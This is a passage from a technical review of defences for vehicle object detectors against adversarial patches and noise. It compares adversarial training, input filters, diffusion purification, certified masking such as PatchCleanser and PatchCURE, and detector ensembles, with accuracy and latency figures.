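| YOLOv10b (Bayer and colleagues) | Patches | People in everyday photographs | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Faster R-CNN (Li, Zhu and colleagues) | Patches and faint noise | Photographs of people | 0.962 | 0.954 |
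| Faster R-CNN (Li, Chen and Hu) | Faint noise | 80 kinds of object in everyday photographs | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Small YOLO v5 (Underload) | Latency attack | Driving scenes | 0.51 | 0.35 |

Bayer and colleagues averaged their score over several overlap thresholds, up to 95%, while the other rows use a single threshold of 50%. The rows cannot be ranked precisely, so the comparison is rough, but the first two losses are clearly much smaller.

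Part of the reason may be that patches leave most of the image unchanged. Losses also look smaller on an easy test. Li, Zhu and colleagues ran the noise-trained detector of Li, Chen and Hu on the same photographs of people, and it scored 0.959, almost as high as the undefended detector's 0.962. The same training recipe had lowered the score by 13 points on the harder photographs with 80 kinds of object. The small loss in the second row is therefore weak evidence of performance on a crowded street, and Li, Zhu and colleagues report no clean score on the harder photographs.

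Noise training lowers detection scores most for small objects. In the tests by Li, Chen and Hu, it lowered Faster R-CNN's score on clean images by 38% for small objects and by 23% for large ones, averaged over several overlap thresholds. A small object in a road image is often a distant one, which the car needs to detect early enough to brake.

Developers can protect clean accuracy by using a milder form of training. *IPG* (2025), a method for generating varied training patches, does this by using equal numbers of clean and attacked images. In free training, developers can repeat each batch fewer times. In tests by Li, Chen and Hu, Faster R-CNN scored 0.757 on clean images and 0.257 under attack with two repeats, and 0.697 and 0.322 with four. Six repeats lowered both scores, to 0.647 and 0.311, so giving up more clean accuracy does not always increase robustness.

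Claims to avoid the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness need strong tests, as the detector RobustDet shows. It uses an extra module to classify images as clean or attacked, and processes the two kinds differently. Its clean score was 0.754, close to the undefended detector's 0.762, and its designers reported 0.415 under attack. Li, Chen and Hu repeated the attack with the same limit of 8 brightness levels, but changed the pixels by 2 levels at a time instead of 8. The score fell to 0.007, lower than with no defence, because the module failed to recognise the attacked images.

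### Overfitting to the training attack

The training objective rewards correct answers only for attacks in S. A network can therefore lower its loss by learning patterns specific to the training attack, and its accuracy against other attacks may not improve at all.

Li, Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial training did not carry over even from one kind of patch to another. They trained Faster R-CNN on square patches alone and tested it on AdvPatch, a printable pattern that hides people from detectors. It scored 0.354, slightly below the 0.373 of a detector with no defence. It scored 0.016 against AdvTexture and 0.008 against AdvCaT, two attacks that cover a person's clothing with an adversarial pattern.

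Bayer and colleagues optimised a patch against YOLOv10b, trained the detector on it, optimised a new patch against the trained detector and repeated the cycle up to five times. When each detector trained only on the newest patch, new patches from the various rounds lowered its score by an average of 0.10 more than plain grey squares of the same size did, so this extra loss comes from the pattern itself.

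Using three patches per round helped, but a detector trained on the latest patches did worse against the previous round's patches than its predecessor had. Training on the patches from every round fixed this, although patches from later rounds still worked in part. When each detector trained only on the newest patches, the attacks also grew stronger, and second-round patches did more damage than first-round ones to 21 YOLO detectors that had received no adversarial training.

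The tests were digital and covered one class of object, and another way of making the patches could change the numbers. Optimising one patch took about three and a half hours on a desktop GPU, which limited how many rounds the team could run.

### Mixing attacks during training

One remedy is to train on several kinds of attack at once. Li, Zhu and colleagues first tried training the detector on larger patches to prepare it for patterned clothing. Doubling the patch's side length lowered the detector's AdvTexture score from 0.51 to 0.25, perhaps because the larger patch hides too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

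Training on small patches combined with faint noise over the whole image worked better. The noise prepares the detector for changes anywhere in the picture and leaves the object recognisable. This combination raised the score from 0.35 to 0.73 against AdvPatch, from 0.02 to 0.25 against AdvTexture, and from 0.01 to 0.20 against AdvCaT. Splitting each patch into 64 pieces and keeping the half with the largest gradients raised the scores further.

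The full method, PBCAT, worked better on some of the three detectors tested than on others. Two of them were FCOS, a simpler one-stage design, and DN-DETR, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The attacker in these tests had complete knowledge of each trained detector.

| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
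| Faster R-CNN | Faint noise | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FCOS | Faint noise | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| DN-DETR | Faint noise | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

PBCAT had the highest score in every column for each detector, although its training didn't include patterned clothing. Its benefit ranged from 4 to 60 points. Noise training alone made FCOS more vulnerable to AdvPatch and gave DN-DETR no protection against the clothing. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from one detector will hold for another.

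An attacker without access to the trained detector does much worse. Li, Zhu and colleagues made two kinds of patch using an ordinary Faster R-CNN, and these reduced its scores to 0.32 and 0.54. The version trained with PBCAT scored 0.91 and 0.86 against the same patches. It also detected people wearing real adversarial clothing in most frames of four videos.

### Stronger backbones and more data

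Most detectors start with a backbone already trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Earlier researchers used an ordinary backbone and began adversarial training only when they trained the detector itself. Li, Chen and Hu started with a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet.

This improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. On the photographs with 80 kinds of object, Faster R-CNN's clean mAP50 rose from 0.41 to 0.49, and its score under attack rose from 0.19 to 0.26. A more modern backbone, ConvNeXt-T, raised them to 0.55 and 0.32. It has about as many parameters as the old one, so the gain came more from its design and training than from its size. The undefended detector scored 0.62 on clean images and almost zero under attack. A better backbone therefore recovered about two-thirds of the clean accuracy lost to the older form of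 adversarial training.

The robust backbone also seems to help against unfamiliar attacks. In the comparison by Li, Zhu and colleagues, a noise-trained Faster R-CNN with an ordinary backbone scored 0.01 against AdvTexture, and one with a robust backbone scored 0.31. Their training differed in other ways too, so the backbone may not account for the whole gap.

Later training can reduce the benefit. Li, Chen and Hu had to update the backbone at a tenth of the normal rate while the detector learned its task. Updating it at the full rate lowered the score under attack from 0.32 to 0.21, and the clean score from 0.70 to 0.54, on the dataset with 20 kinds of object.

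Longer training on the detection images could not replace the robust backbone. There were only 16,551 of them, and the benefit levelled off even when the team trained for ten times as long. The extra ImageNet images also had to be attacked ones, since ordinary backbones are trained on ImageNet too without becoming as robust. A company that wants a robust YOLO detector would therefore probably have to repeat the ImageNet stage for its own backbone, which would take three or four times the usual computation with two or three attack steps.

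## What can input pre-processing remove before the model sees the image?

Input pre-processing can protect a detector that a company cannot retrain. The detector receives a processed version of each frame instead of the original, and a developer can often use the same pre-processing step with several detectors. Pre-processing also changes clean frames, and it adds between a fraction of a millisecond and several seconds of delay.

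### Fixed filters

Median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, for example the fifth-largest of the nine values in a 3 × 3 square. If an attacker turns a single pixel white, the filter removes it, because the median comes from the other eight pixels. The filter therefore works well against attacks that change a few scattered pixels. It doesn't help inside a patch, where the attacker controls all nine pixels and therefore the median. Median blur also erases real details one pixel wide, such as the lettering on a distant sign.

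Bit-depth reduction rounds brightness to fewer levels. With 8 levels instead of 256, each level covers 32 brightness steps. If faint noise moves a pixel from 100 to 108, the change disappears because both values fall in the 96 to 127 range. If the noise moves it from 100 to 92, the pixel drops to the next level down and the change grows from 8 steps to 32. When pixel values are spread evenly, a shift of 8 crosses a boundary for one pixel in four. The filter then removes the noise from three-quarters of the pixels and makes it four times as strong in the rest. The average change is still 8, so any protection comes from breaking up the pattern the attacker calculated.

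JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 patterns, from smooth to very fine. It then divides each pattern's strength by a number from a table and rounds the result. Fine patterns usually have larger divisors. A fine pattern of strength 15 with a divisor of 40 gives 0.375, which rounds to zero and removes the pattern. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) reports that Dziugaite and colleagues found JPEG made a model more robust even at a quality setting of 75, which barely changes how the picture looks. Shin and Song later questioned how well this works as a defence. An attacker can put the noise into coarser patterns that survive rounding, and compression can leave artefacts that were not in the model's training data.

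None of these filters does much against a printed patch. Its shapes are as large and its contrasts as strong as a road sign's, so a filter strong enough to erase the patch would also erase the sign.

A learned filter can be more selective. *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* describes one that compresses the image into features an attacker cannot easily manipulate and rebuilds the image from them. During training, a second network pushes the filter to produce similar features for clean and attacked versions of the same image. The filter works with one-stage and two-stage detectors and can also resist patches, but it lowers mAP on clean images.

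### Random transformations

An attacker who knows a fixed filter can try to calculate noise that survives it. Random transformations make this harder. For each frame, the software picks several operations, such as a slight rotation, a colour shift and a blur, and applies them with random strengths. Drawing five different operations in order from a list of 20 gives almost 1.9 million possible sequences.

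Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, applied many individually weak transformations in random sequences and reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times higher than that of earlier defences. Random transformations later proved much less secure against stronger attacks than such tests suggested, because an attack only has to survive most of the sequences. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Preprocessing Defenses* reports that most random defences had too little randomness to withstand even standard attacks, which do not account for it. Stronger transformations add randomness but also make objects in clean images harder to recognise.

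On a vehicle with a tracker, even moderate randomness can help. Under Apollo's rule, an attacker needs six consecutive misses to delete a track. Suppose the software randomizes its pre-processing independently for each frame, and the attack works on half of the possible choices. The chance that the detector misses the object in six given consecutive frames is 1.6%. If the attack works on 90% of the choices, the chance rises to 53%. The same randomness can also make the detector miss real objects in clean frames. If the software rotates or crops the image, it must also convert the detector's boxes back to the original coordinates.

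The time each transformation takes also matters. Bunzel and Klause (2024), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Image Preprocessing Defenses Under Runtime Constraints*, built a framework to time the transformations that earlier researchers had combined in random defences. They added new ones for denoising, geometry, colour correction and morphology, which thickens or thins shapes. In their tests, replacing the slow functions with these could cut the runtime by 71.03%, and the substitutions raised accuracy on both clean and attacked images by more than 14%.

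A saving of 71% would reduce a 40 ms defence to about 12 ms, which fits within the 33 ms between frames of a camera running at 30 frames a second, but a 200 ms defence would still take 58 ms. Random selection also makes the processing time vary from frame to frame, because some draws contain several slow functions. Removing the slowest functions from the list therefore reduces the longest processing times as well as the average.

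### Finding and masking a patch

A patch covers only part of the image, so a defence can try to locate and remove only that part. The methods differ mainly in how they detect a patch.

Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) looks for abrupt changes in brightness. It measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours, scales this difference to a value g between 0 and 1, and averages g over small blocks. In blocks with a high average, it darkens each pixel:

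x′ = x · (1 − s·g)

Here s sets the strength of the smoothing, and the software keeps the bracketed term between 0 and 1. With s = 2 and g = 0.3, a pixel's brightness falls from 200 to 80. The software leaves blocks below the threshold unchanged. LGS needs no training, but it can also darken lettering, railings and leaves, which have sharp edges too, and an attacker can print a smoother patch to evade it.

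Jedi uses entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values in a window are:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i. A window of plain sky with one value has an entropy of 0 bits, while a window with 16 equally common values has 4. Adversarial patches tend to be highly varied. Jedi marks the windows with unusually high entropy, uses a small network to complete the outline of the patch, and fills the area with content estimated from its surroundings. Bunzel (2024), in *Patching the Cracks*, likewise looks for patches in high-entropy regions, with a method that needs no prior training. Gravel and foliage can have high entropy too, and a patch limited to a few flat colours can have little.

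Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a network to classify each pixel as part of a patch or not. An attacker may disturb this network too and leave holes in the mask it produces, so a further step compares the mask with possible patch shapes and completes it. The completed mask is guaranteed to cover the whole patch if the patch has one of the expected shapes and the network's initial mask differs from the true patch by no more than a set number of pixels. Because SAC learns from examples, it can miss patches that look very different from those in its training data.

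Masking works best when the patch lies outside the object the detector needs to recognise. If a poster makes the detector report a pedestrian who is not there, covering the poster removes the false detection. A patch on a stop sign is harder to handle, because the detector has to recognise the sign from whatever remains visible. Adversarial clothing such as AdvTexture can cover most of a person, so masking the whole pattern would also hide the person from the detector, which is the attacker's goal.

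### Purification with a diffusion model

Purification rebuilds the whole image, usually with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The software first adds random noise to the camera frame:

xₜ = x + t·z

where z is a random value for each pixel, with a standard deviation of 1, and t sets the noise level. If t is 40 brightness steps, an attacker's change of 8 steps is only a fifth of the typical noise. The red background and white letters of a stop sign still differ by much more than the noise, so their shapes survive.

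The network D then estimates the clean image, and the software moves part of the way towards that estimate:

x_new = x + (t_new − t) · (x − D(x, t)) / t

Suppose a pixel has the value 130 at noise level 10 and the network estimates a clean value of 100. A step to noise level 8 moves the pixel to 124. The network then makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner picture, and the process repeats until almost no noise remains.

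A single step from t to zero would return the network's initial estimate, which for a very noisy picture tends to be a blurred average of many possible images. Small steps let the network correct that estimate gradually, but each one requires at least one pass through a large network. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) timed several purifiers on 256 × 256 pixel images, using an Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU. DiffPure, the best-known method, took 4.13 seconds with 100 steps, or about 41 ms a step. A car at 50 km/h travels 57 m in those 4.13 seconds. Another method ran the purification eight times and took 47 seconds.

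More noise also takes longer to remove. In tests reported in *DRIFT* (2025), DiffPure took 5.5, 11.1 and 17.1 seconds as the diffusion time rose in three equal steps, and used about 7 gigabytes of memory. DRIFT's filter-based defence took 0.4 milliseconds and used 0.03 gigabytes.

Too little noise leaves part of the attack in place. With enough noise, clean and attacked images become practically indistinguishable, but so do different objects, and the network may rebuild a stop sign as some other sign, even in a clean frame. The risk is probably greatest for distant objects, which cover few pixels and disappear in the noise first.

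NADD is designed to make higher noise levels safe. During the early denoising steps, it pulls the image towards a target whose distance from the input is random within a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit keeps the image similar enough to preserve the object, and the lower limit prevents the process from copying the attack back in. NADD stops this correction before the final steps and adds a little fresh noise along the way. Against a strong set of attacks limited to 4 brightness steps, it classified 44.2% of images correctly, 2 percentage points more than the previous record.

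Purification works better against faint adversarial noise than against patches, because added noise weak enough to preserve the shapes of a road sign will usually preserve the shapes of a patch too.

### Fewer denoising steps

NADD needs 29 steps and took 1.08 seconds on the H100, about a quarter of DiffPure's time. Each step still takes around 37 ms, so even one would be too slow for a camera running at 30 frames a second. Reducing the number of steps is not enough unless each step also becomes faster.

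Other purifiers need only one or a few steps and run them on a smaller representation of the image. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) describes a one-step purifier, OSCP, which computes

x̂ = Dec( F( Enc(x), t* ) )

An encoder compresses the image, a consistency model removes noise at a fixed level, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. The consistency model learns from a slower diffusion model to give the same clean result from any point along the denoising path, so it can remove the noise in one step.

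Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, trained a similar model on attacked images and reported about 0.2 seconds per image, compared with 0.8 for OSCP and 53 for DiffPure. The DiffPure figure is more than ten times what Nguyen and colleagues measured. The number of steps and the hardware can change these timings, so ratios within one set of tests are a better guide than absolute times.

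At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds 2.8 m to the stopping distance. For the car in the earlier example, which already had a delay of 184 ms, this would be too slow for a hazard 20 m away but acceptable for one 30 m away. A purifier that handles one image at a time would also output only five frames a second, so the tracker would need longer to confirm a new object.

Fast purifiers tend to lose fine detail. DBLP compensates by finding edges in several blurred copies of the input and using them to guide the reconstruction. This edge guidance raised accuracy under attack from 74.2% to 75.6%. Accuracy on clean images was 78.2%, slightly below the undefended classifier's 80.6%.

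These scores depend strongly on the attack and the network. With a limit of 8 brightness steps, DBLP kept 74.2% accuracy against an ordinary PGD attack and 63.0% against one that used a diffusion model. Huang and colleagues trained the purifier with noise designed to mislead a ResNet-50 classifier. When they put it in front of a vision transformer, a different type of network, accuracy under the diffusion-based attack was 38.2%. DiffPure's accuracy with that transformer was 16.6%, so part of the drop comes from the network rather than the purifier's training.

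Another approach removes some of the noise before the diffusion model runs. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) combines an anti-aliasing filter, which smooths jagged edges, with a diffusion model that restores resolution. Against attacks of up to 8 brightness steps, accuracy was 56% with the filter alone, 41% with the diffusion model alone and 68% with both. The filter neutralised a large share of the attacks in under a second.

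Diffusion time depends largely on image resolution, according to the same paper. A 1080p camera frame has about 32 times as many pixels as the images Nguyen and colleagues used. If the time grew in proportion, NADD would need around 34 seconds per frame on an H100. A developer can shrink the frame first, but distant signs and pedestrians may then become too small to detect.

### Masking every possible position

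A defence that searches for a patch can miss it. Certified masking avoids the search by covering every place where a patch could be. For an image of width Lₓ and height L_y, a patch of width pₓ and height p_y, and masks of width Mₓ and height M_y, *CertMask* gives the number of masks in a simple grid as

N = ⌈Lₓ / (Mₓ − pₓ)⌉ × ⌈L_y / (M_y − p_y)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The masks have to overlap by the width of the patch, because otherwise a patch on the boundary between two masks would stick out of both. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with a patch of 32 × 32 and masks of 64 × 64 needs 7 × 7 = 49 masks. Masks of 88 × 88 reduce this to 16, but each one then hides 15% of the picture instead of 8%.

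PatchCleanser, an influential defence for image classifiers, must run the model once for each mask. If all the masked copies of the image get the same label, it returns that label. If some get a different label from the majority, it applies every mask in turn to each of those copies. If one of them keeps its label under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

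The proof starts from a clean image that the model labels correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask covers it completely, so the masked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask. The model therefore gives the correct label under that mask, and still does when any second mask is added. If the model gives a wrong label under a different first mask, it won't repeat that label under every second mask, because one of them covers the patch and the model then gives the correct label. The proof holds whatever the attacker prints and however much they know about the defence, provided that the patch is no larger than the developer assumed.

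With 49 masks, PatchCleanser runs the model 49 times if the predictions for all the masked copies match, and another 49 times for each copy with a different prediction. Ten such copies would bring the total to 539 runs. The defence is therefore slowest on attacked or ambiguous frames, when the vehicle may need the answer most urgently.

*CertMask* removes the second round. Its masks overlap more, so exactly k of them cover any possible patch position. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. Covering every position twice takes 98 masks in the example, so the model runs 98 times on every frame. PatchCleanser needs fewer runs when the labels agree and far more when many disagree, so CertMask's fixed number makes the running time easier to predict. CertMask also raised certified accuracy by up to 13.4%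 over PatchCleanser, with clean accuracy close to that of the undefended model.

### Exchanging proof for speed

The other way to limit a patch is to use a network whose features each depend on a small part of the image. That part is the feature's receptive field. Along one side of the image, the number of features that a patch can affect is at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

where p is the patch width, r the width of the receptive field and s the distance between neighbouring receptive fields, all in pixels. With p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, the patch can affect 6 features along each side, or 36 in total. A network with a grid of 26 × 26 features would still have 95% of them intact and could outvote the rest. If each receptive field covered the whole image, the patch could affect every feature.

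Such a network needs only one run, but features that depend on small areas carry little information about large objects. PatchGuard, an early defence of this kind, had a clean accuracy of only 54.6% on ImageNet, whereas standard networks exceed 80%. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reported in *PATCHCURE* that many of the more accurate certified defences needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model.

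PatchCURE combines small receptive fields with PatchCleanser's double masking. It divides a network into an early part with small receptive fields and a later part with large ones. The early part runs once, and double masking then covers groups of its features instead of pixels, so only the later part runs for each mask. Dividing the network closer to its output makes the defence faster because less of the network is repeated, but the network loses some accuracy.

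Xiang and colleagues measured the results on an RTX A4000, a workstation GPU, with 224 × 224 images and a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's answer is correct and provably unchanged by any such patch. The last column gives the average time per image as a multiple of the undefended vision transformer's.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second | Relative time |
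|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 | 1 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 | 1.1 |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 | 1.0 |
| PatchCURE, divided halfway | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 | 5.6 |
| PatchCURE, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 | 96 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 | 91 |

The fastest version lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points and adds almost no processing time. Raising certified accuracy from 44.2% to 61.6% makes the defence almost 100 times slower. The halfway version is a poor compromise for a camera running at 30 frames a second, because it uses nearly the whole interval between frames to gain 3 points of certified accuracy.

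The fastest version is also the most sensitive to larger patches, because each of its features covers a strip 32 pixels wide and the full height of the image. On the road, a patch looks larger in the image as the car approaches. The developer therefore has to choose masks for the largest patch the car must withstand, and the proof doesn't apply to larger ones.

Some certified methods guarantee an alarm instead of a corrected answer. They run the model once for each mask and raise an alarm if any labels disagree. The fastest version of PatchCURE certified 64.7% of images in this mode, compared with 44.2% when recovering the label. Its clean accuracy also fell to 64.7%, because masks can make the labels disagree on clean images and trigger false alarms. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of guarantee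 to images that the model misclassifies or labels inconsistently under different masks, which earlier methods could not certify.

Certification normally takes place on a labelled test set, because the procedure requires the correct answer for each image. The results show how often the proof held in testing, but not whether it holds for the frame a vehicle is currently processing. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images after deployment, when they may already contain a patch.

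### Certified masking for object detectors

CertMask and PatchCURE assign one label to each image, so the labels for the masked copies can be put to a vote. A detector instead outputs boxes, which may differ in number and position from copy to copy. A mask can also hide a distant pedestrian completely, so disagreement between copies is weak evidence of an attack. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues surveyed certified patch defences for vehicle perception. They describe core techniques that carry over to detection and segmentation, but also stress unsolved problems.

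ObjectSeeker adapts masking to detectors by dividing the image with horizontal and vertical lines. For each line, it hides one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps the sides. If a line separates the patch from enough of an object, one masked image shows that part of the object without the patch. ObjectSeeker collects the boxes from all the runs and removes duplicates. It does not require the patch's size in advance, which suits a moving camera. Its guarantee covers only hiding attacks. It can also add false detections, because it can accept a box found in only one masked image.

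Ten lines in each direction produce 40 masked images, plus the original. Wu, Guo and colleagues ran a small YOLO detector on a Jetson AGX Xavier, and it took 15 ms per image. At that speed, it would need about 615 ms to process all 41 images in sequence. A car moving at 50 km/h would travel 8.5 m before it had the complete list of boxes.

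## When does an ensemble resist an attack that fools one model?

An ensemble uses several different models, whereas ObjectSeeker runs a single detector many times. An ensemble resists an attack only if enough of its models still produce correct outputs, so its value depends on how often they fail together.

### What a vote can gain

Suppose three models each give a wrong answer on 20% of attacked images, and the majority decides. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two of them fail on the same image is

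3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or 10.4%. Five such models would be outvoted on 5.8% of images, and nine on 2.0%. If the three models always fail on the same images, the vote is wrong on 20% of them, so the ensemble costs three times as much as one model and gains nothing. A vote can also do worse than its members. If exactly two models failed each time, with the pairs taking turns, the vote would be wrong on 30% of images.

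A majority vote also needs members that are usually right. If a patch hides a stop sign from each detector in 70% of frames, a majority of three independent detectors would miss it in 78%.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) gives an example from network security, where models look for intrusions in data traffic. Three kinds of ensemble averaged 0.87 in balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on each class) on the test set with transferred attacks, but some of the individual models scored higher.

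### Why attacks transfer

Models fail together because an attack built for one often works on another. The earlier example of a network with one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones suggests why. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), the weak clues are real patterns in the data, so networks trained on separate samples of similar pictures tend to learn the same ones. An attack that shifts those clues misleads all the networks that rely on them.

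The gradients of two models show how much they have in common. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of their losses for the same image, the cosine of the angle between them is

cos φ = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

A small change of size ε in the direction of g₁, the first model's loss gradient, raises the second model's loss by about ε‖g₂‖ cos φ, where g₂ is the second model's gradient and φ is the angle between the two. With a cosine of 1, the change raises that loss as much as one designed for the second model. With a cosine of 0.3 it raises it 30% as much, and with a cosine of 0 almost not at all. In tests on handwritten digits, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that this alignment accurately predicted how well attacks transferred. The increase also depends on the length of g₂. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient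 Regularization*, use differences in gradient length to explain why an attack can transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the opposite direction.

Perpendicular gradients stop an attack built for one member, but an attacker who knows every member can add their gradients. With K perpendicular gradients of equal length, the combined change has 1/√K of the effect on each model that a change of the same size aimed at that model alone would have. The attacker therefore needs about √K times as much distortion, or 1.7 times for three models and 3.2 times for ten. That could make faint noise visible, but it matters less for a printed patch, which is meant to be visible.

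### Making the members differ

Combining detectors with different architectures is an obvious choice for an ensemble. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, made ten patches for each of 28 fast detectors and tested every patch on every detector. Patches made for large models usually transferred better than those made for small ones. Patches made for RT-DETR, which uses a transformer, and for YOLO-NAS transferred much less than those made for recent YOLO versions. However, patches from most other groups of detectors harmed YOLO-NAS more than its own did, so a detector whose patches transfer poorly can still be vulnerable to patches made for other models.

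The evidence is divided on whether mixing YOLO with the slower R-CNN family helps. *DePatch* (2024) reports that attacks transfer strongly within each family and less well between them. It suggests that R-CNN detectors are harder to evade because they examine many more candidate boxes, each of which is another chance to find the object. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports successful transfer in both directions. An attacker can also prepare for a mixed ensemble. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), patches optimised on two detectors together greatly reduced the accuracy of other detectors.

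Training data can make models more or less alike. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different attacks it takes to break a given share of a group of models. It compares three groups of handwritten-digit classifiers. The models in the first group differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the second also differed in their training data and settings, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. The third group took the most attacks to break.

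The team then trained 20 of these varied classifiers further on 240,000 digits labelled by a single teacher network. Breaking 85% of the classifiers now took far fewer attacks, although each classifier was about as robust on its own as before. A company that uses one large network to label the training images for all its detectors might weaken its ensemble in the same way, and testing each detector separately would not reveal the weakness. Road scenes are much more complex than digits, so the size of the effect could differ.

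Adversarial training can also make models more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that adversarially trained classifiers were sensitive to similar parts of the image, even when their architectures differed. Ordinary PGD attacks transferred between them about as well as the strongest attack designed for transfer. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that networks whose outputs change only slowly as the image changes are individually more robust, but that attacks transfer between them more often.

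Developers can instead add a penalty for shared weaknesses to the training loss. *Learning from Peers* (2025) summarises several versions. TRS pushes the members' gradients towards right angles to each other and smooths the models. GAL reduces the overlap between the changes that fool each member. ADP makes the members' predictions differ on the less likely labels, so that they can still match on the right one. DVERGE finds each member's weak clues and trains the others not to share them. According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, most such methods need a lot of computation or noticeably reduce accuracy.

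Adding a different kind of sensor can help, because a printed pattern may hardly affect its data. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so a patch that hides a pedestrian from the camera should leave most of the pedestrian's shape in the lidar data. However, an attacker can inject false points into that data, and lidar is little help in reading the wording on a traffic sign.

### Weak defences in combination

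He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations, using small standard images and assuming the attacker knew every component. They found a successful attack for every image they tried.

One combination, feature squeezing, compares a classifier's answers for the original image, a version with fewer colours and a version smoothed with a median filter, and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. On handwritten digits, beating the combination took 23% more distortion than beating colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it took less, 0.60 compared with 0.95. A combined defence should not be easier to beat than one of its parts, but the two attacks had different aims. The attack on the combination had to produce the same wrong answer with and without squeezing, while the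 other only had to work after colour reduction.

Another combination used a general classifier and specialists, each trained on some of the digits. An attack by He and colleagues made every relevant classifier agree on the same wrong digit, using 81% more distortion than was needed to fool a single classifier.

The last combination joined three separately designed attack detectors and raised an alarm if any of them did. Evading all three took 60% more distortion than attacking the unprotected network, and the changes were still invisible. This was partly because attacks transferred between detectors. Attacks built to evade the detector designed by Metzen and colleagues also evaded the other two 51% and 92% of the time.

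*ATHENA* (2020) is more optimistic. It accepts that two or three image transformations cannot stop every kind of attack, but argues that many varied ones can make up for each other's weaknesses. It trains a separate classifier for each transformation, using images altered in the same way as those the classifier will receive. The results of He and colleagues suggest that some part of such an ensemble must also stay secret, because an attacker who knows all the members can optimise an attack against them together.

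### Combining the answers

The software first matches the boxes that different detectors return for the same object, then applies a fusion rule to decide which to keep. Suppose three detectors give a patched stop sign confidence scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.3. A majority vote drops the sign, because only one detector scored it above the threshold. Averaging the scores keeps it, because the mean of 0.33 is slightly above the threshold. Affirmative fusion, which accepts a box from any detector, also keeps it.

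The best rule for combining detectors depends on whether the attacker wants to hide a real object or create a false one. The table covers three hypothetical detectors that fail independently and are each fooled by 20% of attacks of either kind.

| Rule for accepting an object | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector reports it | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| A majority report it | 10.4% | 10.4% |
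| All report it | 48.8% | 0.8% |

An ensemble that accepts any member's detection gives the best protection against attacks that hide objects and the worst against attacks that add fake ones. It also keeps every member's false detections in clean frames. If each of ten detectors independently adds a false box in 2% of clean frames, the ensemble has at least one false box in 18% of clean frames. A false box might make a car brake for something that isn't there.

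An ensemble's resistance also depends on how it combines its members' scores. *CEAR* (2026), a certified ensemble method, compared fixed weights with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the members' outputs. The geometric median, which one extreme output has little influence on, gave higher certified accuracy when the members were confident and the attack was small. Fixed weights were more reliable against larger attacks.

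### Why the cost grows with every member

Each member has to process the frame, so an ensemble's computation grows almost in proportion to its size. For AdROD, the ensemble of generated YOLO detectors described earlier, Wu and colleagues give the time per frame with K members as

(1.148K + 1.63) λ

Running each ensemble member takes 0.938λ, generating its weights takes 0.169λ and changing its input takes 0.041λ. Combining the results adds a fixed 1.63λ. In total, three members take 5.1λ, ten take 13.1λ and thirty take 36.1λ. Running the members in parallel on several chips could shorten the delay, but the vehicle would need extra power and hardware.

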